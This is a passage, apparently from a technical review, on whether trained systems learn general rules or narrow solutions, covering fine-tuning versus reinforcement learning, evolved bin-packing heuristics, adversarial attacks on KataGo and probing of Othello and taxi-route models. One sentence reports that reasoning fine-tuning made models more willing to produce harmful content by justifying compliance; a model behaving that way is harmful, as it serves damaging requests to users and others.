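| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

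The figures for new direction words count single steps, not whole routes. Reinforcement learning raised every score, while further fine-tuning lowered them all, which is strong evidence of a difference between the methods as the researchers used them. But a model that solves only 15% of the card problems with new values has hardly learned a general rule. Reinforcement learning also failed without some fine-tuning first, and it could not repair a model that had already been fine-tuned too much.

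### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training data cause the problem, not fine-tuning itself. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Qwen model solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles when the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right", as in training, but none when the prompt renamed them.

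The researchers then gave the model prompts with the new names but counted only the old names as correct, and it scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training, much as the CoinRun agents ignored the coin.

| Training of the Qwen model | Sokoban, new move names | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values of 11 to 13 |
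|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Answers with varied instructions | 84–92% | 9% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning with varied instructions | 97–100% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55–76% | 10% | 80% |

Using random words for the moves in training fixed the model's failures on new names but didn't help it with harder puzzles. Examples with worked reasoning did help with those. Varying the card values in training did little for cards worth 11 to 13 until the researchers added reasoning, possibly because the training values never went above 10.

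These results show that fine-tuning can generalise, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The worked reasoning came from another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also picked the saved version of each model with the highest average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores. With a Llama model, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on problems with five cards, at 37% against 23%.

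Later work mostly supports the view that generalisation depends on the training data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that poor generalisation after fine-tuning may come from unfavourable training conditions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which fine-tuning generalises to solution methods that are common enough in its examples. Reinforcement learning generalises more widely in that model because it explores and learns a balanced mix of methods.

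With a fixed amount of training, more variety can make results worse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to maths problems and then tested it on other subjects. Training on 2,500 problems eight times gave a score of 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, while training on 20,000 problems once gave 46.8%. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that giving AlphaEvolve fewer examples can help. But when Ren and colleagues trained the model on all 20,000 problems eight times, the score rose to 63.3%, so variety helped once the model had enough training.

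The same training that improved the models' performance on new subjects also made them more likely to produce harmful content on request in a safety test, apparently because they learned to justify complying while reasoning.

### From 29 blocks to 488

A system trained on very little data can sometimes generalise to much larger problems. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a neural network on 70 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, each with at most 29 blocks. The network then solved all 90 test puzzles, which had up to 488 blocks, by picking one move after another without looking ahead.

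The training puzzles varied in the number of blocks, their starting positions and the goal. But there were only 70 puzzles, whereas CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. The network receives a list of facts, such as "block 3 is on block 2", and processes every fact of the same type in the same way. Adding or renaming blocks does not change how it handles each fact, so it does not have to learn this from examples. The puzzle also has a simple general solution, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

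Even so, the training method mattered. Aichmüller and colleagues let the network guide a systematic search for solutions, then trained it on what the search found. When they trained the same kind of network with a method based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program, it solved only 31% of the test puzzles.

The network did much worse on some other tasks. Without look-ahead, it solved 14% of a set of Sokoban puzzles, some on much larger grids than those in training. It solved no instances of the 24-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle on a 5 by 5 grid, because the search never found a solution during training and the network had no successful examples to learn from.

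Even with blocks, its success rate dropped from 100% to 79% when the researchers used the network to guide a search on the test puzzles. They attributed this partly to the huge number of possible moves and partly to the network's scores. The network could still rank the moves available in one position, but its scores were unreliable for comparing different positions in puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

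### A model that cannot solve a solved puzzle

The 15-puzzle is the 4 by 4 version of the same sliding puzzle. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million random boards, each followed by a list of moves that solves it. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm that generated the training solutions.

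When Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then an illegal one. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the symbol for "finished". It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, leaving less than 3% for all other outputs combined.

The cause is easy to find because the training data are simple. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would probably contain none. The model had almost certainly never started from a board one move away.

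The model's training data did, however, include the last move of a million solutions, and the model makes such a move correctly at the end of nearly every puzzle. There the position comes after a long list of moves, whereas the test board appears at the very start. A rule that used only the current position would give the same answer in both cases, so the model's method evidently depends on how the position came about.

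Easy starting boards are therefore the kind of variety missing from training. A million more random boards would include very few easy ones, but anyone can make an easy board by starting from the solved puzzle and sliding a few tiles.

### Gone or only moved

Suppose someone adds boards one to five moves from the solution to the training set, and the model then solves them all. It may have learned to work from the current position, or it may have learned some extra responses for very easy boards. Testing it on boards ten moves away would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided none were in the training set. If the model still fails on those, the added training has only changed which boards it fails on.

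The CoinRun agents passed a test like this when they found coins outside the part of the level where training coins had appeared. KataGo failed one each time a retrained attacker beat it with a slightly different ring. Testing a retrained Go program requires a search for new attacks, because the program has already trained against the old ones. The search must use at least as much computing power as before, and the program must be allowed the same number of visits.

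By that standard, the nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat but not safe. The original ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won more than 95% of games at 4,096 visits. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits levelled off after about 1,400 GPU-days and won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with only about a quarter of the computing power used to train KataGo.

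## Do programs found by search work on new instances?

KataGo's weaknesses are spread over millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. When an optimiser produces a short program instead, people can read the code and sometimes predict which new instances it will fail on.

### How the search works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. The user supplies an evaluator and a skeleton program with one function left to improve. FunSearch picks two stored programs, favouring short, high-scoring ones, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last. A language model then writes another version. The evaluator runs it on a chosen set of inputs and combines the results into one score, usually the average. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run out of time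 or give invalid output, and stores the rest for later prompts.

The search keeps several separate populations of programs. Periodically, it empties the worst half of them and restarts each from a good program in one of the others, so that it does not get stuck on one idea. It generated about a million programs to reach the published results.

The preference for short programs makes lookup tables less likely, but a short program can still contain numbers that work only on the instances it was scored on.

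For some tasks, a program found by search doesn't need to work on new instances. A cap set is a set of points on a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, the largest found up to then. The set is valid whether or not the program works in nine dimensions. FunSearch's other well-known result, a rule for packing items into bins, is useful only if it works on items that weren't used in the search.

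### A rule for packing bins

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before any later items are known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard method, *best fit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. Another old method, *first fit*, uses the earliest opened bin that has room.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a packing rule on 20 instances of 120 items each. Item sizes were whole numbers drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin had a capacity of 150. The best program scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item.

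| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest of them if there is a tie. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) worked out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that this rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. Those gaps all score less than an empty bin, which is always available and scores 0.99 because even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 in it.

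If a bin has 60 units of space left and the next item has size 50, best fit packs the item there unless a fuller bin has room. The remaining 10 units are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts the item elsewhere, in a new bin if necessary. It keeps the 60 units for an item of size 53 to 60, which would waste at most 7, or for one of size 20 to 38, which would leave room for another item.

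Waiting only helps if a suitable item turns up. Each new item has an 8 in 81 chance (about 10%) of being between 53 and 60. The chance of getting at least one is about 41% over the next five items and 88% over the next twenty. The rule is therefore likely to leave bins half empty near the end of a short sequence. Herrmann and Pallez's tests fit this explanation. With 500 items, the evolved rule used about 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average, but with fewer than about 90 items, best fit did better.

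The rule also depends on there being no small items. If items of size 10 can arrive, they can fill the gap of 10 that best fit leaves, so there is little reason to avoid it. Avoiding it can even use more bins. If every item has size 10, best fit puts 15 in each bin, but the evolved rule stops at 12 because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20. For 600 items, the evolved rule needs 50 bins and best fit needs 40.

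This is a heuristic in the partial-rules sense. It works for a good reason on instances with many items and no small ones, but the program doesn't check whether those conditions hold.

### Numbers written into the code

Herrmann and Pallez replaced the evolved rule with a simpler one that has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. If the item would leave a gap of at most $a$ in some bin, it goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise it goes into a bin where it would leave a gap of at least $b$, or into a new bin if there is none.

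With $a=5$ and $b=24$, this rule used 2.71% fewer bins than best fit on FunSearch's own distribution, and 0.71% fewer than the evolved rule. They also tested it with bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with only about 8% of items smaller than 20. A version with $a=1$ and $b=21$ beat best fit by 3.39% and the rule FunSearch had evolved separately for this case by 0.12%.

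On several other uniform and Weibull distributions, the best version of the simple rule again beat both best fit and the evolved rules. But Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of $a$ and $b$ for each distribution, while the evolved rules kept their original numbers. They acknowledge that their rule is just as specialised once $a$ and $b$ are fixed. For example, if every item is much smaller than $b$, the rule fills bins of capacity $c$ only up to about $c-b$, so it needs about $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as necessary. With $c=150$ and $b=24$, it uses about 19% more bins than necessary.

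The form of the rule and a method for setting its numbers together carry over to new distributions. Setting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. FunSearch's program has this form, but its numbers are already set for one distribution.

Changing only the units changes how the evolved rule packs. Suppose the sizes were in centimetres and someone converts them to millimetres, so that items run from 200 to 1,000 and bins hold 1,500. The problem is the same, and best fit packs the items exactly as before. But for the evolved rule, the gaps of 1 and 2 that scored 4 are now gaps of 10 and 20, which score less than an empty bin. The rule now avoids almost perfect fits and accepts the wasteful gaps it used to avoid. This is brittleness in the strict sense, and it can be found just by reading the code.

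Reading the code doesn't always help as much. FunSearch's rule for the Weibull distribution scores each bin by adding up three fractions, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to run many experiments to describe what it does. Roughly, it puts an item in a bin that the item fills exactly. If there isn't one, it uses the emptiest bin, provided that leaves a gap of more than about 20 (a number that isn't in the code). Otherwise, it opens a new bin.

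### Evolved and hand-made rules on twelve datasets

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved packing rules with five hand-made ones. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a similar method whose full version also evolves a description of each program in words.

The evolved rules did well on new instances from the training distribution. The next table shows how far the rule with the nine gap scores exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins, as a percentage.

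| Items per instance | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.3% |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |

The rule worked on new instances, so it had clearly not just memorised the 20 it was trained on. Its advantage grew on instances much longer than any it was scored on during the search, as one would expect if it gains by waiting for suitable items.

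Sim and colleagues then ran all ten rules on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best fit came first overall and had the best average on ten of the datasets. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12, using on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% for best fit. Yet on Weibull instances with 10,000 items, it used only 0.37% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.00% for best fit.

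The rule with the gap scores came second overall, but its code suggests that this result may owe more to first fit, the old method it falls back on, than to anything the search discovered. Many of these datasets have bins that hold 1,000 or more, and some hold over a million. In bins that large, a gap of 21 or less is rare, so the program nearly always picks the earliest bin with room, as first fit does.

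Best fit won on all but two of the datasets, and evolved rules won on those two. One of the two has Weibull item sizes, and the rule that won on it had evolved on a Weibull distribution. The other has bin capacities of 100 to 150, close to the capacity of 150 for which FunSearch had evolved the winning rule.

Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules with a standard tuning program. This changed the rules' overall results by between −2.5% and +0.9%, and they suggest that no amount of tuning could make such specialised rules general. However, they tuned each rule on instances from its original distribution, where the numbers were already good, whereas Herrmann and Pallez got their gains by tuning to each new distribution. The two results are compatible, and suggest that the numbers need to change when the distribution of items changes.

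Sim and colleagues also tested changes in the order of the items separately from changes in their sizes. They kept item sizes between 20 and 100 and used an evolutionary search to find sequences on which one rule beat all the others. They found 100 such sequences for every rule except one hand-made method, so even rules with poor averages were the best on some sequences. On the sequences they had not won, the two FunSearch rules evolved on items of these sizes came within 1% of the winner in 20% and 28% of cases, compared with 12% for best fit. The evolved rules therefore worked better than best fit on unusual orders, as long as the sizes stayed in the range they had evolved on.

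### Scoring programs on more varied instances

The search might have found a more general rule if it had scored programs on a wider range of instances. In *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for packing. They first ran FunSearch's published Weibull rule on 1,000 items with bins of size 500, five times the original. It used 61.7% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 1.2% for best fit. They then reran FunSearch on 128 instances of 200 to 2,000 items each. In the same test, the new rule used 1.2% more bins than the lower bound, the same as best fit, and the two were close in every other test.

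Using varied instances removed the disastrous failures, but also nearly all of the advantage over best fit. This makes sense if the advantage came from numbers suited to one kind of instance, since no single choice of numbers suits every kind.

Liu and colleagues' method evolves a set of ten rules that do well on different instances, and this set did better than best fit in almost every test. But the set's score on each instance is the score of its best rule there. Someone packing items as they arrive cannot try all ten rules and keep the best result, because every placement is final, so they would need a way to pick the right rule in advance. The comparison is fair for route planning, because a driver can calculate ten routes and take the shortest.

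Several methods from 2026 let the instances evolve too. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, treat the search as a game between two kinds of program. Solvers pack the items, and generators produce instances. If $\text{gap}(s,x)$ is how far solver $s$ falls short of a reference solution on instance $x$, the score for solver $s$ against generator $g$ is

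$$U(s,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[\text{gap}(s,x)]$$

The search favours solvers that lower this number and generators that raise it. In each of eight rounds, the method finds a mixture of the existing generators that is hard for the existing solvers, then searches for a new solver that does well against that mixture. It does the same in reverse for the generators. A small share of the instances always comes from an ordinary distribution, which keeps the solvers from specialising too early.

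One generator learned to produce sequences that look easy to pack at first but leave awkward gaps later. The next solver accepted a looser immediate fit to avoid those gaps. Ke and colleagues compared the results with EoH, which uses the same program search but a fixed distribution of instances. The figures are percentages above a lower bound.

| Test instances | Best fit | Fixed instances | Evolving instances |
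|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, as in EoH's training | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Three items fill each bin exactly | 12.66 | 12.11 | 7.11 |
| Hard28, random order | 8.45 | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02 | 40.02 | 12.45 |

On Hard28, a set of 28 difficult instances, the largest improvement came when the smallest items arrived first. In that order, best fit fills its early bins with small items and has no suitable items left to pack with the large ones. There was hardly any improvement when the same items arrived in random order. The more robust solver also did better on the ordinary distribution, unlike the rule evolved on varied but fixed instances.

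Ke and colleagues also tried the method on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They trained on one size of problem, and the benefit of evolving the instances carried over to larger maps but was proportionally smaller there. On maps with up to 200 cities, it reduced the excess length by 73% compared with EoH, from 0.77% to 0.21%. On maps with more than 1,000, the reduction was 29%, from 4.20% to 3.00%.

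Variety alone explains part of the improvement. Training on a fixed mixture of five kinds of map helped, and so did training the latest solver and generator against each other without keeping earlier ones, but neither worked as well as the full method. Keeping old generators probably matters because a solver that adapts to the newest one can get worse on maps from earlier ones.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) keeps many specialist programs. It sorts instances into a grid by features such as the spread of distances between cities, and stores the best program for each cell. It repeatedly takes two programs from distant cells and evolves instances on which one beats the other. When the instances were fixed rather than evolved, the average excess length on the travelling salesman problem rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12%,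 so in this system keeping specialists contributed more than evolving instances did.

The specialists still got worse on larger problems. Gungordu and colleagues trained them on maps of 50 cities and took the best route from five programs. In the stronger of their two sets of results, the excess length rose from 5.03% at 50 cities to 10.96% at 200, but the best competing method's rose more, from 5.51% to 14.05%. The researchers also trained programs on 100-item versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. On 500 items, a simple hand-made method was 0.135% short of the best possible value. The best of three evolved programs did worse, at 0.177% short, and the best of five did better, at 0.118%.

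An average can hide that a program is specialising. In *Accelerating Dynamic Route Re-solving via Robust Solver Evolution in Automatic Heuristic Design*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a route solver as it evolved on 50 training maps. As the search went on, the solver clearly improved on fewer and fewer of the maps, while its results on most barely changed or got worse. When customers moved or cancelled a fifth of the way through a route, solvers evolved on the original maps took about three times as long to replan as solvers evolved on the changed ones.

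To address this, Ma and colleagues evolved new programs on half of the maps and used the other half to decide which to keep. They also penalised slow or uneven solving times. These changes made replanning 2.2 times faster on average with one search method and 4.4 times faster with another. The second half of the maps guides the search in every round, so it is not a held-out test, but a program now has to do well on maps that were not used to make its latest changes.

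The broadest claim so far is that programs can carry over to different problems. In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved heuristics on several source tasks together, then applied them without further search to 32 variants of vehicle routing and job scheduling. The heuristics had the lowest average objective values among nine automated methods. This is good evidence that scoring on several tasks helps, but comparing the heuristics with other automated methods doesn't show how close they come to the best hand-made ones.

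### Programs for every size

A proof can sometimes show that a mathematical construction works at every size, which no set of tests can do. Georgiev and colleagues describe two modes of AlphaEvolve that illustrate when a proof is worth attempting.

In search mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Its score is that of the best object it produces. The winning programs tend to make large, rough improvements early on and fine adjustments later. A program found late in the search may be useless from any other starting point, but the user needs only the object.

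In generalizer mode, a program's score is an average over many values of $n$. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the researchers used many large primes $p$, which gives little credit to tricks that work only for small ones. The three-dimensional construction, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, uses

$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac{1}{8}$$

of the $p^3$ points in the space. For $p=5$ this is 53 of 125 points, and for $p=13$ it is 697 of 2,197. For $p=7$, which leaves remainder 3, the formula gives 128.5, which cannot be a number of points. So the formula is exact for infinitely many primes but fails outside its stated range.

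Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived this formula and its proof from AlphaEvolve's program. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues also compared the formula with the sizes AlphaEvolve had recorded for several primes. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

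The improvements over earlier constructions were small. In all three cases the largest terms matched those already known, and the four-dimensional construction closely resembled a published one. The results are still strong evidence that an optimiser scored on finitely many cases can find a rule that holds for infinitely many, as the general-rule view predicts.

Georgiev and colleagues found that, when they wanted a general program, it helped to show AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small $n$. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas. Solutions for large $n$ may contain many details that matter only at that size, and a language model could copy those details instead of finding the general pattern. They also got better results when a single run covered related instances, such as geometric problems with different numbers of points and dimensions. The two findings are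 compatible because the first concerns the examples shown to the language model and the second concerns the cases used to score its programs.

All 20 training instances in FunSearch's packing run had the same number of items, the same bins and the same range of item sizes, so the score did not favour programs that would still work when these changed. There was also no proof that the program would work on new instances.

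Proofs can also expose weaknesses in hand-made methods. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to look for instances on which standard heuristics do badly, for problems including bin packing and knapsack. They then worked out the pattern behind these instances and used it to develop constructions with proofs. Some of the resulting bounds improved on ones that had barely improved in over a decade. A method that does well on every benchmark can still have such bad cases, because benchmarks seldom contain instances designed to make it fail.

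## Can looking inside a system tell which it has learned?

Anyone who reads FunSearch's packing rule can work out that a change of units will break it. A neural network has no such code, but researchers can record every number it computes and change any of them mid-calculation. This can help them tell a general rule from a narrow solution when both have given the same answers on every test so far.

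### Reading and changing activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input. To read a quantity out of them, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts the quantity from the activations, and test it on cases it wasn't trained on. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one can do further computation on them.

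An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A network that receives a list of moves in a game may just pass the list through its layers, and a powerful probe could compute the board position from that list. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network that predicts any process well will contain numbers that correlate with the real variables of that process, whether or not the network uses those numbers to make its predictions.

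Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the behaviour follows. Activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues used to study arithmetic, copies activations from one run into another. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example of a second method, steering, in which researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Such a test supports an interpretation of a feature only if the output changes in the way that interpretation predicts, because almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

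### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of arbitrary symbols, one for each square played. The input did not show which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board.

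After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but when tested on games with any of the four first moves, the copy still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

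At the best layer of the trained network, a nonlinear probe got 1.7% of the board's squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate came mostly from the network's training rather than from the probe itself. Linear probes got more than 20% wrong on both networks.

The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where memorised games cannot explain success, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the adjustment targeted the probe's reading of the board and not the moves, these results are strong evidence that the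 network computes legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records discs as the current player's or the opponent's, not as black or white. A black disc switches between the two on every turn, so no single weighted sum gives its colour. Linear probes worked once the researchers labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", and they could control the network's predictions by adding simple vectors to its activations. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues also found hints of more than one circuit for predicting legal moves near the end of the game.

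### A taxi model with an impossible map

Othello-GPT's legal moves did come from an internal board, but legal moves alone would have been weak evidence of one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and continues until the board is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are hardly ever full.

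The researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. The table gives the results, including a test in which the network's turns were sometimes replaced with random legal ones.

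| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Consistency score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The consistency score, which Vafa and colleagues call compression precision, compares two routes that have reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any series of turns that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both and score 1.

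The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network had not learned the street map.

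### Losing its place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They could read the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to replace the taxi's position with another, in cases where both positions were one move from the destination but in different directions. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8.0% when the edit used random intersections.

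To test whether the network had learned the streets, researchers inserted its pattern for one intersection and gave it a legal move. For 76.6% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most. The network therefore has a mostly accurate internal map and uses it.

The illegal moves have another cause. The network packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the true position weakens late in a ride when the destination is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then become the stronger one, and the network picks a move that would be legal there. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of those in the map test but 0.1% of those in training. The random errors in the earlier comparison did not reproduce this kind of failure.

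When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the consistency score from 0.524 to 0.691. Many of the failures were therefore errors in using a map that the network had, though many rides with detours still failed.

The original conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the nearly-shortest one. Both networks also broke down after a few detours, so their behaviour matches the internal evidence.

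A network's design also affects how well it uses its map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues report that a network as deep as the large one but narrower made mistakes about a third as often, although its map was no better.

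### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well using a different rule from the one researchers have in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

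The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. When trained on 1% of the true forces from our solar system, the network made poor predictions. The researchers also trained it on 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

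This method tests what a network learns easily, not what its activations contain. In 100 further tests with simple made-up functions of the masses, positions and velocities, the network often gave different answers for nearly identical situations. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it uses separate heuristics for separate tasks. But the task itself may explain part of the network's difficulty with forces. A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass, which the comparison model received directly.

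Predicting an orbit does not require calculating forces. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from the shape of an ellipse decades before Newton explained them with gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs of both methods in transformers trained on a simpler version of the task. They gave the networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, because the original network received each axis as 7,000 unrelated symbols and learned only roughly which ones were close together. They also added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up.

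| Past positions available | $R^2$ for reading the force | $R^2$ for reading the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first row is less surprising than it looks. For positions $\mathbf r_t$ at short intervals $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a_t$$

where $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that has only two positions must compute something close to the acceleration to predict the third. With 100 positions it can fit the whole ellipse, and those networks predicted better. Liu and colleagues only read activations and did not change them, so their results don't show that the networks use either quantity. They do show that failing to find Newton's law is weak evidence that a network has learned no rule.

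Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, which they trained further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. The taxi network similarly has similar patterns for intersections that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that this helps it avoid illegal moves when it mistakes one intersection for another, because a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one. A network that groups situations by their legal moves can therefore still have a good map, although it can also use the grouping in place of one.

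### One picture, two networks

Two networks can even give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 candidates at a time, with no fixed target. The other had the same design and was trained by gradient descent to copy that picture.

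A single neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could see what each neuron contributed. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the bred network and lasted through the later ones, but in the trained copy it appeared only in the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the size of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the copy it produced meaningless distortions.

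Both networks reproduce every pixel correctly, so neither has overfitted or failed to generalise. Their internal difference matters if someone wants to modify the network or train it on a related picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that disorganised internal structure also harms generalisation where training data are sparse, but an experiment in which networks learn every pixel of one picture cannot test this. They examined only three pictures in depth, and note that other ways of using gradient descent might produce better-organised networks.

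### Tracing changed answers

For large language models, internal evidence usually covers only part of a calculation. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, took 677 GSM8K problems and either replaced the names or reformatted the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three older models went from a right answer to a wrong one on 45.1% (Mistral-7B), 33.5% (Llama-3-8B) and 28.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the problems.

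| Model | Right to wrong, new names | Right to wrong, new number format | Corrected by patching | Corrected by steering |
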